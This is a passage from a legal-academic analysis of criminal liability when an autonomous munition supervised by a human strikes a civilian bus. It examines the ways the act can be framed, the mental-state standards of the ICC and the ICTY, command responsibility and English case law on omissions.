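The corporal knew what was happening but did not launch anything. Gaeta's account covers the corporal only if the corporal counts as a user of the weapon, a term she applies to both the operator and the commander who decides to use it. A court might say that the corporal was using the munition from 6:00 onwards. If it says instead that only the sergeant used it, then the sergeant performed the act without a guilty mind, while the corporal had a guilty mind but performed no act, and the law cannot combine the two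 to convict anyone. Bo's account solves this problem by making the corporal liable for failing to press the button.

The corporal's liability depends partly on the wording of the treaties. Gaeta observes that "directing" an attack seems to cover every step of decision-making, while "launching" or "making" one seems limited to the actual use of violence. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court could therefore argue that the corporal helped direct the attack by supervising the munition and choosing to let it continue. Additional Protocol I refers to making civilians the object of attack, which describes the corporal's conduct less well, but it is more open to omissions. The corporal's lawyer would stress the Protocol's narrow idea of an act and the lack of a rule on omissions in the Court's statute.

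A small change to the console could remove the prosecutor's need to rely on commission by omission. If the console prompted the corporal every ten seconds to choose whether to continue, and the corporal pressed "yes" while looking at the bus, the corporal would have acted, though the harm and the corporal's state of mind would be unchanged. It would be odd for guilt to depend on the console's design, which is one reason for the law to treat a deliberate failure to stop the weapon as seriously as a decision to let it continue.

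If the sergeant instead knew that a bus used the road every morning at 6:20, launched the weapon anyway and went to bed, the act element is met under Gaeta's account, and the sergeant's knowledge may satisfy the mental element. An account limited to failures to press the abort button would not cover this case, because the sergeant had no button at the time.

### The five versions

The table applies both accounts to a case in which one soldier launches the munition and another is at the console. It covers only the material element, and a conviction would also require the right mental element.

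| Version | Soldier at the console, on Bo's account | Soldier who launched, on Gaeta's account |
|---|---|---|
| A: approval needed | No omission needed, because approving the strike is an act | Launching only puts the munition in the air; the soldier who approves makes the attack |
| B: 30 seconds to stop | Can commit the crime by omission | Performs the attack |
| C: 5 seconds to stop | Unable to react to the lock-on, but perhaps able to act on an earlier warning | Performs the attack |
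| D: link jammed | Unable to stop the munition, but perhaps able to protect the bus in another way | Performs the attack |
| E: no stop function | Unable to stop the munition, but perhaps able to protect the bus in another way | Performs the attack |

In version C, the soldier at the console could be liable for ignoring a lookout who reported buses ten minutes before the lock-on. The prosecutor would then base the case on those ten minutes rather than the final five seconds. That case would be harder to prove, because at that stage a strike on a bus was only a risk.

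On Gaeta's account, versions B to E are identical for the soldier who launched, because the power to stop the munition does not affect who performed the attack. On Bo's account, whether the soldier at the console can be guilty depends largely on that power. This gives armies an awkward incentive to remove the abort button, or to give operators only five seconds to use it, because either would protect operators from prosecution for failing to stop the weapon. Gaeta's account weakens the incentive only a little, because a soldier who launches in good faith will usually lack the mental element.

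Bo proposes a treaty duty to deal with this. Her argument shows that nobody can fairly be convicted of failing to stop an unstoppable weapon, but not that every weapon must be stoppable. A state could accept fewer prosecutions in return for a weapon that resists jamming. Her claim that there would otherwise be "no accountability" is too broad if it is meant to cover every case, since she accepts that deliberately using such a weapon against civilians is a war crime. The claim is strongest for a weapon launched in good faith that goes wrong later, when a person watching could have been the only one with the knowledge and means to prevent the deaths.

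## What the operator must have known or intended

If two soldiers each fail to press the abort button while a munition dives on a bus, but only one has recognised the bus, criminal law treats them very differently. Even when a court accepts that the operator's conduct satisfies the material element of the crime, the prosecutor must still prove the mental element, and courts differ on how much knowledge or intent is enough.

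### The ranking of mental states

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describe the mental states that national legal systems recognise. Applied to an operator in version B, from most to least blameworthy, they are:

- **Direct intent:** the operator lets the munition continue in order to hit the bus.
- **Knowledge, or indirect intent:** the operator has no wish to harm the passengers but is practically certain that the munition will hit them, and lets it continue, perhaps to avoid having to explain an abort.
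- ***Dolus eventualis*:** the operator realises that the vehicle is quite likely a bus and accepts that outcome or is indifferent to it.
- **Recklessness:** the operator realises that the vehicle may be a bus and takes an unjustified risk.
- **Negligence:** the operator does not notice the risk, but a reasonably careful person would have.

*Dolus eventualis* comes from civil-law systems, used in most European states, and recklessness from common-law systems, such as those of the United Kingdom and the United States. The two overlap so much that scholars still argue about the difference. Roughly, *dolus eventualis* also depends on the operator's attitude to the result, so an operator who sincerely hopes that the vehicle is armoured may be reckless but not have *dolus eventualis*.

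### The Rome Statute

Article 30 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* requires "intent and knowledge" unless another provision sets a different standard. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance, such as the civilian status of a target, if they are aware that it exists.

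The word "will" makes it hard to fit risk-taking into this definition, but judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) at first disagreed about whether it fits. Badar's *Some Reflections on Article 30 of the Rome Statute* recounts that a pre-trial chamber read Article 30 in 2007 as including *dolus eventualis*. A year later, the same chamber avoided relying on the concept in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga and a co-accused. According to Coco's *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), another chamber rejected the concept in 2009 and required the accused to be almost certain that the consequence would follow. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) says that the Katanga case reaffirmed this strict reading.

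Bo and her co-authors still describe the question as open for war crimes, but an operator's lawyer would have the better argument. Article 28 makes military commanders answerable for some crimes that they "should have known" about, so the drafters knew how to write a lower standard, yet they included nothing like it in Article 30.

For attacks on civilians, the Elements of Crimes also require that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. In its 2014 Katanga judgment, excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, an online legal database, the trial chamber divided the mental element into four parts. The accused must have directed the attack intentionally, intended civilians to be its object, been aware that they were civilians, and been aware of the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

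It is less clear whether an operator who recognises the bus and lets the munition hit it, without wanting it hit, intends civilians to be the object of the attack. The pre-trial judges in the Katanga case said that the offence "first and foremost" covers direct intent. Coco cites Kai Ambos, who thinks the attacker must aim to harm civilians, and Héctor Olásolo, who thinks it is enough to accept that harm as a necessary consequence of some other aim. Olásolo's view fits this case better, because the bus is the only thing the munition is about to hit, and an operator who knows that and lets the munition continue can hardly claim to be attacking something else.

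The answer could change if the munition were diving on a real armoured vehicle with the bus alongside, because the prosecutor would then have to charge the separate crime of causing clearly excessive incidental harm. According to Coco, a footnote in the Elements requires the accused to have personally judged the harm excessive, and an operator who simply trusted the machine will probably not have done so.

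### The Yugoslavia tribunal

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) applied a lower standard. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over a campaign of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo. It took the mental element from Additional Protocol I, under which an attack on civilians is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully". According to the ICTY's summary of the judgment, this includes recklessness but excludes mere negligence.

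That summary takes its definition from the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which describes someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Despite the label "recklessness", this sounds more like *dolus eventualis*, and a trial chamber of the same tribunal read it that way in 2013. An operator who noticed the risk but sincerely hoped that the vehicle was armoured might therefore escape conviction.

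The judgment is harder to interpret on the victims' civilian status. As the Case Matrix Network quotes it, the prosecution must show that the accused "was aware or should have been aware" of that status. "Should have been aware" describes negligence, which the judgment otherwise excludes, and the tribunal's own summary mentions only awareness. Reading the judgment as accepting recklessness about civilian status is a reasonable compromise, but the judges did not state that standard explicitly. In doubtful cases, they required the prosecution to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

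The tribunal has closed and will never try a drone operator, but a national court applying the Protocol could follow its judgments.

### Learning the truth after launch

An abort window matters to the mental element because a soldier who launched a munition in good faith may learn what it is about to hit while still able to stop it.

In the time budget for version B, the operator realises after 17 seconds that the target is wrong, and pressing the button is effective until second 26. The operator therefore has nine seconds in which they both know about the error and can act on it. There is no such period in versions C and D, or in version B if the operator takes 28 seconds to recognise the bus. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, warns that the mental element may be impossible to prove once weapons act too fast for effective supervision.

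A defence lawyer could object that if the conduct was the launch, even the nine seconds come too late, because criminal law generally requires the guilty mind to exist at the time of the conduct. The Case Matrix Network quotes the ICC's pre-trial judges as writing that the crime "is committed when the attack (or the act of violence) is launched", which gives this objection some support.

One reply is that the attack continues until impact. The judges said when the crime can first be complete, but not when an attack ends. Suppose a caretaker locks a storeroom without knowing that somebody is inside, hears shouting an hour later and leaves the door locked. He locked it innocently, but it would be strange to deny that he is now imprisoning that person. In the same way, a soldier who recognises the bus and lets the munition continue is attacking it from then on.

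The other reply treats the failure to press the button as the conduct, so knowledge and conduct both fall within the nine seconds. But the prosecutor then has to rely on commission by omission, with the difficulties already described under the Rome Statute. Article 30 would add another, because the operator must mean to engage in the conduct, which here means deliberately leaving the button alone. Somebody who freezes in panic or reaches for the wrong control does not meet that requirement.

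At the ICC, the first reply is the safer argument when the same soldier launched the munition and watched it, because it does not depend on a general rule on omissions. When the operator took over the console only after launch, the second reply is safer, at least before a national court that recognises commission by omission.

### Mistakes and trust in the software

Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility only if it negates the mental element. An operator who honestly mistakes the bus for an armoured vehicle does not know that the target is civilian, and so has a complete defence to the charge at the ICC. As Coco explains, the mistake does not have to be reasonable. It must concern a fact that matters to the crime, so mistaking one bus for another is no excuse.

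The operator must also have actually made the mistake, and judges may doubt a far-fetched claim. When the Yugoslavia tribunal considered whether a sniper could have mistaken the victims in Sarajevo for soldiers, it noted that they were boys in civilian clothes, the weather was good and there was no military activity in the area that day. For the bus, a court might ask how sharp the video was, how long the bus was in view and whether the operator had zoomed in on it.

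Most operators who make this mistake will do so because they relied on software that made it first. Coco concludes that over-trust in a machine will usually rule out intent and knowledge. It can also rule out recklessness if the operator trusted the software so completely that they never considered it might be wrong. That would probably leave only negligence. An operator who never questioned the software therefore has a better defence than one who had doubts and suppressed them.

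Training operators to distrust the software would not be a simple solution. Coco notes that reports on the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American warship USS Vincennes list too little trust in the computer's assessment among the causes.

How much risk an operator perceives may also depend on how the army describes the software. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 civilian vehicles and 2 armoured ones use the road each day. If the software recognises every armoured vehicle but misidentifies 1% of civilian vehicles as armoured, it will lock on to four vehicles a day on average, two of them civilian. An operator who has heard only that the software is "99% accurate" may think that 1% of lock-ons are wrong, when half are. Recklessness depends on the risk that the accused actually noticed, so this misunderstanding would help the defence, unless the operator had seen that half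 of last week's lock-ons were wrong.

Bo and her co-authors think that users may generally assume that the people who developed and tested a weapon did so in good faith, since nobody in an army can check everything personally. But a legal review may lead to warnings in the weapon's manual, and ignoring them can be evidence of what the user knew. If the manual says not to use the munition over roads open to civilians, an operator who has read it will struggle to claim that they never thought of the danger. Even so, an operator can know that the software is unreliable on such roads without knowing that a particular vehicle is a bus.

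**Deliberate ignorance.** An operator might also switch off the video in order to deny later having seen a bus. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. Coco quotes a definition under which the accused realised that a fact was highly probable but avoided confirming it so that they could deny knowing it. The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed that the ICC treat this as knowledge. Coco found no ICC case that does so, and points out that even if the court did, the prosecutor might fail to prove that the operator intended to make civilians the object of the attack. The case would be easier to prove in a court that accepts recklessness, because an operator who avoids checking for a bus they think is probably there has noticed the risk.

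### Four operators

In each of these cases the link works and the operator could have stopped the munition in time.

The first operator sees the bus and lets the strike proceed. That operator has at least knowledge, and has direct intent if they want the passengers dead. Coco has little doubt that an operator who recognises the machine's error and deliberately does not correct it could be guilty of a war crime. That seems right for both kinds of court, although at the ICC the defence could still raise the objections about omissions and timing.

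The second operator sees an ambiguous shape and does nothing. If the operator thought "that could be a bus" and accepted the possibility, this is *dolus eventualis*, which is probably not enough to convict at the ICC. A court following the Galić judgment could convict, but the ambiguity that makes the operator reckless also helps the defence, because the safeguard for doubtful cases favours acquittal if a reasonable person could have believed that the shape was an armoured vehicle. A conviction would therefore require video too unclear for the operator to be sure of a bus but clear enough that no reasonable person would have believed in an armoured vehicle, and few videos will meet both conditions.

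The third operator's console sounds an alarm for a possible civilian vehicle, and the operator ignores it because the last 40 alarms were false. An operator who sincerely thought "false again" made a mistake of fact and was at most negligent. One who thought "probably false, but I can't be bothered to check" was reckless, because a glance at the video would have shown whether the alarm was correct. The console log would look the same in both cases. A claim of mistake is more believable after 40 false alarms than after two.

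The fourth operator has stopped watching and does not know that the munition has locked on to anything. The operator is negligent, but negligence is not enough for a conviction at the ICC or under the Protocol. Some national laws punish it, and an army may discipline the operator. The result would be different if the operator had looked away to avoid seeing, or had realised that looking away might cost lives. In the second case, the court would have to judge the earlier decision to stop watching.

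| Operator in version B | Likely mental state | Enough at the ICC? | Enough for a court following Galić? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the bus and lets the strike proceed | Knowledge or direct intent | Probably | Yes |
| Sees an ambiguous shape and does nothing | *Dolus eventualis* or recklessness, if the operator noticed the risk | Probably not | Possibly, if no reasonable person could have believed the vehicle was armoured |
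| Ignores an alarm after many false ones | Recklessness or negligence, depending on what the operator thought | Probably not | Possibly if reckless, not if negligent |
| Has stopped watching | Negligence | No | No |

Proving what the operator knew or intended may be harder than applying the standard. The Katanga trial judges said that a court may infer intent from facts such as the methods used in an attack and the number and status of the victims. Those facts are useful evidence of intent when a militia raids a village, but with the bus they mostly show what the software did.

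Coco mentions a proposal to make operators explain why they did not veto a strike. An operator could not write an explanation in 30 seconds, but could choose between "armoured", "civilian" and "unsure". The record would help a court distinguish an operator who believed the target was armoured from one who believed it was civilian.

### Bo's gap for indiscriminate attacks

The second operator shows why Bo worries about charging indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, which she regards as different in kind. An attack on civilians requires an intention to target them, while an indiscriminate attack involves a lack of targeting, and the person behind it has usually taken a risk. The mismatch is greater under the Katanga trial judgment, which, according to the Case Matrix Network, requires civilians to be the "primary object" of the attack. An operator who lets the munition hit whatever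 is on the road does not make civilians the primary object.

ICC judges have partly filled this gap by treating the indiscriminate nature of an attack as evidence of intent to attack civilians. Coco stresses that the accused must still have been aware, at least, that civilians were in the targeted area. Such evidence could help prove intent when a commander sends dozens of munitions over a busy road, but it is weak against an operator who had 30 seconds to judge a blurred image of one vehicle.

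In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that courts could better reflect the wrong by accepting *dolus eventualis* or recklessness for attacks on civilians. She concedes that even this would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what the person perceives. Under either standard, the second operator could be guilty at the ICC, but an operator who trusted the software completely could not. Jens Ohlin, whom Coco cites, would instead create a new offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime. Courts would then not have to stretch the word "intentionally", and they could punish the new offence less severely than a deliberate attack.

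Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. A soldier who attacks a vehicle because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank commits no war crime today. Heller thinks an accountability gap matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets. Bo replies in her 2025 article that the existing gap is not inevitable, that nobody has good figures on human targeting errors for comparison, and that the word "mistake" can hide failures throughout the targeting process.

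Heller is right that an operator who believes the bus is a tank is no more a criminal than a tank gunner who makes the same mistake. His comparison is less convincing for operators who notice a risk and do nothing, because a gunner who does nothing has not fired, while an operator who does nothing in version B lets the munition hit the bus. Even if the software makes fewer errors than a gunner would, more of the remaining deaths could result from reckless inaction, which the ICC probably cannot punish.

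## Commanders and the people who hold the switch

The International Criminal Court probably would not convict an operator who carelessly fails to notice the bus, but it might convict a careless commander. Under superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, commanders can be guilty over subordinates' crimes that they neither ordered nor wanted. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. Some lawyers hope the same reasoning can close the responsibility gap for autonomous weapons.

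### What makes a commander liable

The treaties word the doctrine differently, but Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds three elements common to all of them:

1. There is a relationship of superior and subordinate.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, that the subordinate was committing a crime, was about to commit one or had committed one.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

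The Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals required that the commander "had reason to know", meaning that information giving notice of the crimes was available to him or her. For military commanders, the Rome Statute's standard is "should have known". Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, read this as a negligence standard because it obliges commanders to seek out information. Suppose villagers have complained to another unit that a corporal's munitions keep hitting cars, and the corporal's captain has never asked how those strikes went. The captain might escape liability under the tribunals' standard but not under the Rome Statute's.

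The first element depends on "effective control". The International Criminal Court (2016) explained the test when it convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, the leader of a Congolese armed movement. A commander must have the "material ability" to prevent or repress the crimes or to submit the matter to the competent authorities. Even substantial influence is not enough. Signs of effective control include the power to give orders that people follow, to discipline or remove soldiers, to withdraw forces and to control their weapons. Several commanders can have effective control at once, so a captain and a colonel may both be liable for the same corporal's crimes.

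The trial judges added that the duty to prevent covers crimes in progress, and that punishing the culprit later does not make up for failing to prevent the crime. In version B, a captain standing behind the corporal has 30 seconds to order an abort or reach over and press the button. A captain asleep in another building can do neither, so the prosecutor would have to look for a failure before or after the attack.

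Bemba received an 18-year sentence for murders, rapes and pillaging by his troops in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The International Criminal Court's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) records that the appeal judges reversed his conviction by three votes to two. The majority held that many of the criminal acts fell outside the charges, and that the trial judges had made serious errors in finding that he had not taken all necessary and reasonable measures. It decided the appeal on those two grounds, so it left the "material ability" test in place.

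The majority's reasoning could still help officers who command from a distance. The majority said the trial judges had not properly appreciated the limits on a "remote commander" who sends troops abroad, and that a commander is not necessarily at fault for shortfalls in how his measures are carried out. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, and noted that Bemba could not point to any attempt to investigate that had proved impossible. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International, in *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility*, shared the fear that remote commanders would shirk their duties.

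Distance should matter less in the bus case than it did for Bemba. A captain 500 kilometres away with live video and a working link can stop the munition about as quickly as one beside the road. The captain would have more difficulty investigating afterwards if the wreck lay in enemy territory and nobody could examine it.

### Whether the weapon can be the subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias want to apply the doctrine of command responsibility to the weapon itself. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, but most of their argument would apply to a munition too. They argue that a commander's relationship with such a weapon "resembles and replicates" the relationship with soldiers. The commander can give it orders, limit its targets, area and time, monitor it and withdraw it. They conclude that it is fair to speak of effective control if the commander can also abort the weapon's operations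 or deactivate it when it misbehaves.

Buchan and Tsagourias are less sure about weapons that act too fast for anyone to intervene or that nobody can reach. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant's isolated network. On this approach, the commander has effective control in version B, perhaps not in version C, and probably not in versions D and E. They suggest that a commander who cannot reach a weapon may still have to warn the enemy that the weapon is on its network. The equivalent here would be to ask the other side to close the road.

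If they are right, the captain could be guilty of a war crime through negligence even though nobody meant to hit a bus. They argue that the material element of the crime is enough, because a munition cannot have a guilty mind in the ordinary sense. They compare the weapon to a mentally impaired soldier who kills civilians. The soldier has an excuse, but a commander who failed to stop the killing is still liable. They also see superior responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty. The Bemba trial judges disagreed and treated it as a way of being responsible for crimes that subordinates commit, although they distinguished it from committing the crimes oneself.

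Spadaro rejects the analogy. She points out that commanders can withdraw, replace or restrict every kind of weapon, yet nobody proposes to treat other weapons as subordinates. Many of the court's signs of effective control, such as promotion, discipline and shared ideology, make sense only for people. Excuses like mental impairment are exceptional among people, whereas a machine never has the mental element. She also argues that a commander can neither punish a munition nor send it to court, and so cannot have effective control over it.

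Her argument about punishment is her weakest, because the Bemba test is worded with "or". The ability to prevent crimes is therefore enough, and someone with a working abort button can at least prevent the strike. Buchan and Tsagourias also have a partial answer, since the trial judges defined "repress" to include "restrain" or "hold back", and a commander can do this to a weapon by withdrawing it or having its software repaired. But the judges also said that the duty to repress includes punishing forces after a crime, which repairing software does not do.

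Few commanders have as complete a power to prevent a soldier's crime as a kill switch gives over a weapon. This shows how different the two relationships are, even though it seems at first to strengthen the analogy. A captain controls a corporal by giving orders that the corporal understands and might refuse, and the court counts disregard of orders as a sign that control is lacking. A munition cannot refuse an order, and Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a weapon that departs from its instructions has processed information differently rather than disobeyed. The US Army's Spider munitions also have a remote off switch, and they are not thought of as soldiers.

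A captain who personally holds the switch is in much the same position as an operator. A court can therefore ask whether the captain carried out the attack, or had a duty to stop it and knowingly failed to, without treating the munition as a soldier. Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, avoids that analogy in another way, arguing that a commander can be guilty of perpetrating a war crime through an autonomous weapon, whatever the weapon's moral status. He concedes that international law deals badly with commanders who are merely reckless.

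Treating the munition as a subordinate would allow a commander to be convicted for negligence, which leads to an odd result. At the International Criminal Court, the corporal who negligently overlooked the bus would be innocent, while a captain who negligently failed to supervise the munition would be guilty. The law accepts a careless commander's liability for human subordinates partly because someone else has committed the whole crime. Spadaro objects that without such a person, the doctrine would conflict with the principle of no punishment without fault. Hers is the better reading of the present law.

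### When the operator is the subordinate

Command responsibility can apply without any analogy if the corporal at the console recognises the bus and deliberately lets the munition hit it. Suppose the corporal has already let munitions hit two civilian cars and boasted about it, and the captain heard the boasts but left the corporal on the rota. The captain could have removed the corporal, started an investigation or put a second person at the console. If the attack on the bus is the corporal's war crime, the captain can be liable for failing to prevent it.

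The captain's liability depends on the corporal's guilt. The Bemba trial judges required that the forces had committed crimes, and cited a Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that the prosecution must prove there were culpable subordinates. Spadaro concludes that the subordinate's crime must be complete, including its mental element. Any doubt about the corporal's guilt therefore protects the captain too. For example, the captain had no crime to prevent if the court decides that failing to press a button is not "directing an attack".

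The prosecutor does not have to name the operator, because judges have accepted that identifying the unit can be enough. This would help if the console log did not record who was on duty, but it would help less with proving the mental element, because it is hard to show what an unidentified person saw on a screen.

The captain may also be liable for failing to act after the strike. A captain who learns the next morning that the corporal let the bus burn has to investigate and then punish the corporal or refer the case to the authorities. The Rome Statute complicates this because it requires the crimes to be "a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control and, as Buchan and Tsagourias note, a failure to punish cannot have caused a crime that has already happened. A new captain who takes command the day after the strike would probably not be liable, because courts have required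 the commander to have control when the crime occurs. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that rule.

A corporal who honestly mistook the bus for an armoured vehicle has not committed the crime, so the captain is not liable as a superior, however poor the captain's supervision was. According to Spadaro, this might be the outcome the first time a weapon malfunctions, but after that both of them are on notice. She thinks the captain may have to take the weapon out of service until someone reprograms it. Even before any accident, commanders should make sure operators understand how the system can fail and how to deactivate it.

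A commander's knowledge of an earlier mistaken strike does not by itself make the next one a crime. Suppose the captain reads the report on the first bus and does not pass it on. A new operator trusts the software and makes the same honest mistake, and a second bus burns. The captain is now much more to blame, but still has no subordinate who committed a crime.

A prosecutor would have to charge the captain directly. The Rome Statute covers committing a crime through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible", which fits a captain who didn't tell the operator about the software's failures. But the captain must have had intent and knowledge, and the International Criminal Court requires virtual certainty about future events. Knowing that the software sometimes fails falls well short of that standard, so the captain's silence could go unpunished at that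 court.

### Orders and rules about aborting

A captain who sees the bus and tells the corporal to let the strike continue has given an order, so the prosecutor does not need to rely on superior responsibility. Buchan and Tsagourias explain that when both direct liability and superior responsibility are proven for the same conduct, courts convict on direct liability and treat the commander's position as a reason for a heavier sentence.

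A general order is harder to judge. Suppose operators have wasted several munitions by calling off good attacks, and the captain forbids all aborts during the next assault. The captain has no particular bus in mind and has not ordered an attack on civilians. If an operator recognises a bus and obeys anyway, the operator may be guilty, and the order is strong evidence that the captain failed to prevent the crime. The court expects commanders, among other things, to issue orders that bring their forces' practice into line with the law, and this order does the opposite. But if operators stop watching their screens because they are not allowed to abort, they may never form the mental element of the crime, and then neither they nor the captain would be guilty on this basis.

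**Who may abort.** Armies often require a more senior officer to approve attacks that could harm many civilians, which makes such attacks harder to carry out. But if only battalion headquarters may abort, they also become harder to stop. In the time budget for version B, the operator has 8 seconds to spare. If calling headquarters takes longer than that, the button is useless unless the operator breaks the rule.

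An operator who recognises the bus but waits on the phone could still have pressed the button, and so may be guilty. The colonel who made the rule would then risk liability too, especially after learning from exercises that calls usually take a minute. The liability of the duty officer who answers the phone is less certain. The Bemba trial judges gave more weight to a person's practical ability to act than to formal legal powers, but they also required seniority in a formal or informal hierarchy. A duty officer whose instructions operators obey probably qualifies as a superior, while a technician who only gives advice does not. A safer rule would let anyone at the console suspend an attack and let headquarters decide whether to resume it.

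Spadaro mentions concern about the mental load on people who operate swarms, and notes that they cannot control a swarm as such, only how its parts respond to one another and to their surroundings. Having more munitions can also overload an operator when they do not form a swarm. Under the earlier time budget, an operator cannot deal in time with a lock-on that comes less than 9 seconds after another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each munition locks on to something once an hour on average, at random times. An operator would face such an overlap about once in 200 hours with two munitions, and about once an hour with 20.

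An operator who is busy with one munition cannot stop the other, so failing to stop it is not a crime. Because the operator has committed no crime, the colonel who assigned 20 munitions to one person is not liable as a superior. Superior responsibility is therefore least useful where understaffing is worst. An operator cannot predict which attack will go unchecked, but a colonel who has seen these figures can be practically certain that some will. That knowledge is relevant to the colonel's own guilt for choosing to attack in this way.

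### Miller's definition of meaningful human control

Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article by a US Army lawyer, uses the doctrine for a different purpose. The American delegation to the UN expert group had complained that "meaningful human control" was too ambiguous. Miller proposes to define it as the control that a commander needs in order to exercise responsible command. The weapon's design must allow commanders to:

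1. understand what it can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces;
2. limit at least the time and the area in which it operates;
3. investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

His main example resembles the bus case. An autonomous weapon hunts tanks along roads, and tests show that it mistakes other objects for tanks slightly more often than a human would. Its commander could keep it away from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic and set up roadblocks. If the weapon were used closer to a town, the commander could add areas where it must not fire. If the weapon still could not tell tanks from civilian vehicles reliably enough, a human would have to approve or supervise its attacks.

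Miller also considers jamming. Commanders may need to be able to set in advance what a supervised weapon will do if it loses its communications link. If an attack is lawful only under human supervision, the commander must set the weapon to stop attacking when the link is lost.

The three requirements do not include a stop function. Version E could meet them if the army limited the weapon's search and could later find out why the weapon had chosen the bus. Whether the army could use it on that road would depend on its error rate and the civilian traffic. This approach sensibly matches control to the danger, but Miller would sometimes require supervision without saying how much time the supervisor must have to abort, so the definition does not clearly separate version B from version C.

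Miller's third requirement may be the hardest to meet, because investigators often cannot reconstruct why an AI system acted as it did. He thinks commanders who cannot find the cause of an accident would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it. He also argues that an error is unforeseeable only the first time. This is too strict, because the software's mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle in heavy rain may reveal little about why it later mistakes a tractor for one in sunshine.

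Miller goes beyond existing doctrine in saying that commanders may be criminally liable for failing to apply the right controls or to investigate. Superior responsibility requires a subordinate's crime, and neglecting precautions is not a war crime in itself. An army could use Miller's definition to set out what its commanders must be able to do, but a commander who fell short of it would not be a war criminal for that reason alone. Miller also mentions disciplining commanders who fail to train their subordinates properly, which is a matter for each army's own law.

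## Liability under national criminal law

A national court might convict an operator whom the International Criminal Court cannot punish, such as one who stopped watching the screen and so never learned that the munition had locked on to a bus. Most countries punish people who kill through carelessness, many have a general rule on when failing to act is a crime, and military law has offences for soldiers who neglect a duty. A national prosecutor can also charge the operator with ordinary homicide instead of a war crime, so the court does not have to decide whether failing to press an abort button amounts to "directing" an attack.

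Soldiers have a defence that careless drivers and doctors lack, because killing in war is not a crime when the laws of war permit it. The prosecutor also usually works for the government that sent the soldier to fight.

### Letting a danger run on

Suppose a sergeant launches the version B munition in good faith, stays at the console, recognises the bus and lets the munition hit it. English judges have found two ways to convict someone who formed a guilty state of mind only after the initial act.

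In the older case, from August 1967, a London constable told a driver, Vincent Fagan, where to stop, and Fagan stopped with a wheel on the constable's left foot. When the constable told him to get off, Fagan swore, said the constable could wait, and left the car where it was, for 25 seconds by the constable's account. The lower court could not tell whether Fagan had driven onto the foot deliberately, but was sure that he had deliberately stayed there. Fagan argued that the driving was over before he meant any harm, and that staying put was a mere omission, according to the law report reproduced in Watson (2020), *Criminal Law (Law Moderations)*.

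Two of the three appeal judges upheld Fagan's conviction for assault. They agreed that nobody can commit an assault by omission, but they treated driving onto the foot and staying there as one continuing act, which became criminal once he intended it. They contrasted this with a motorist who runs somebody over by accident and then deliberately leaves the victim without help, whose act is complete even though its results continue. They also held that a person can commit a battery through an instrument controlled by their own actions, such as a stick or a car.

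The sergeant's position is close to Fagan's, even in the number of seconds involved. The act of firing an ordinary shell is complete when the shell leaves the gun. Launching a munition that the sergeant still supervises and can call off looks more like parking on a foot. The judges' remarks about instruments also fit Gaeta's view of the weapon as its user's tool. On this reasoning, the act ends when control ends, which is at launch in version E and when the jamming starts in version D.

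The third judge, Bridge, dissented. In his view, Fagan did "precisely nothing" after the wheel came to rest. The car stayed on the foot by its own weight, and Fagan only allowed it to remain. This objection to liability is stronger in the sergeant's case, because a munition steers itself. The majority could also point out that Fagan had stayed in his seat, switched off the ignition and announced that he was not moving, whereas the sergeant only watches the screen in silence.

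A later case, *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), avoids the problem. A man squatting in a house fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. The House of Lords held that an accidental act followed by a deliberate omission could be arson. Lord Diplock saw no reason to excuse people who fail to take steps within their power to "counteract a danger that one has oneself created", if they have the required state of mind when they fail to act. He thought the continuing-act theory would give the same result, but that juries would understand a responsibility to act more easily.

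Under *R v Miller*, it does not matter whether the launch is still going on, because the sergeant created the danger, learned of it while an abort would still have worked, and did nothing. Lord Diplock also counted calling the fire brigade as a step within the smoker's power. In version D, a sergeant who knows that the link is dead would likewise have to radio any troops who could stop traffic on the road.

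The Court of Appeal widened the duty in *Evans, R v* (2009). Gemma Evans obtained heroin for her 16-year-old half-sister, saw signs of an overdose and did not call for help because she feared getting into trouble. The court held that people who create or contribute to a situation, and who know or ought reasonably to know that it has become life-threatening, will normally have to take reasonable steps to save the victim. This duty covers a sergeant who should have recognised the bus but never did. It could also cover the scout who reported armour on the road and later sees the bus coming, since the report may have contributed to the danger.

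### A supervisor who did not launch

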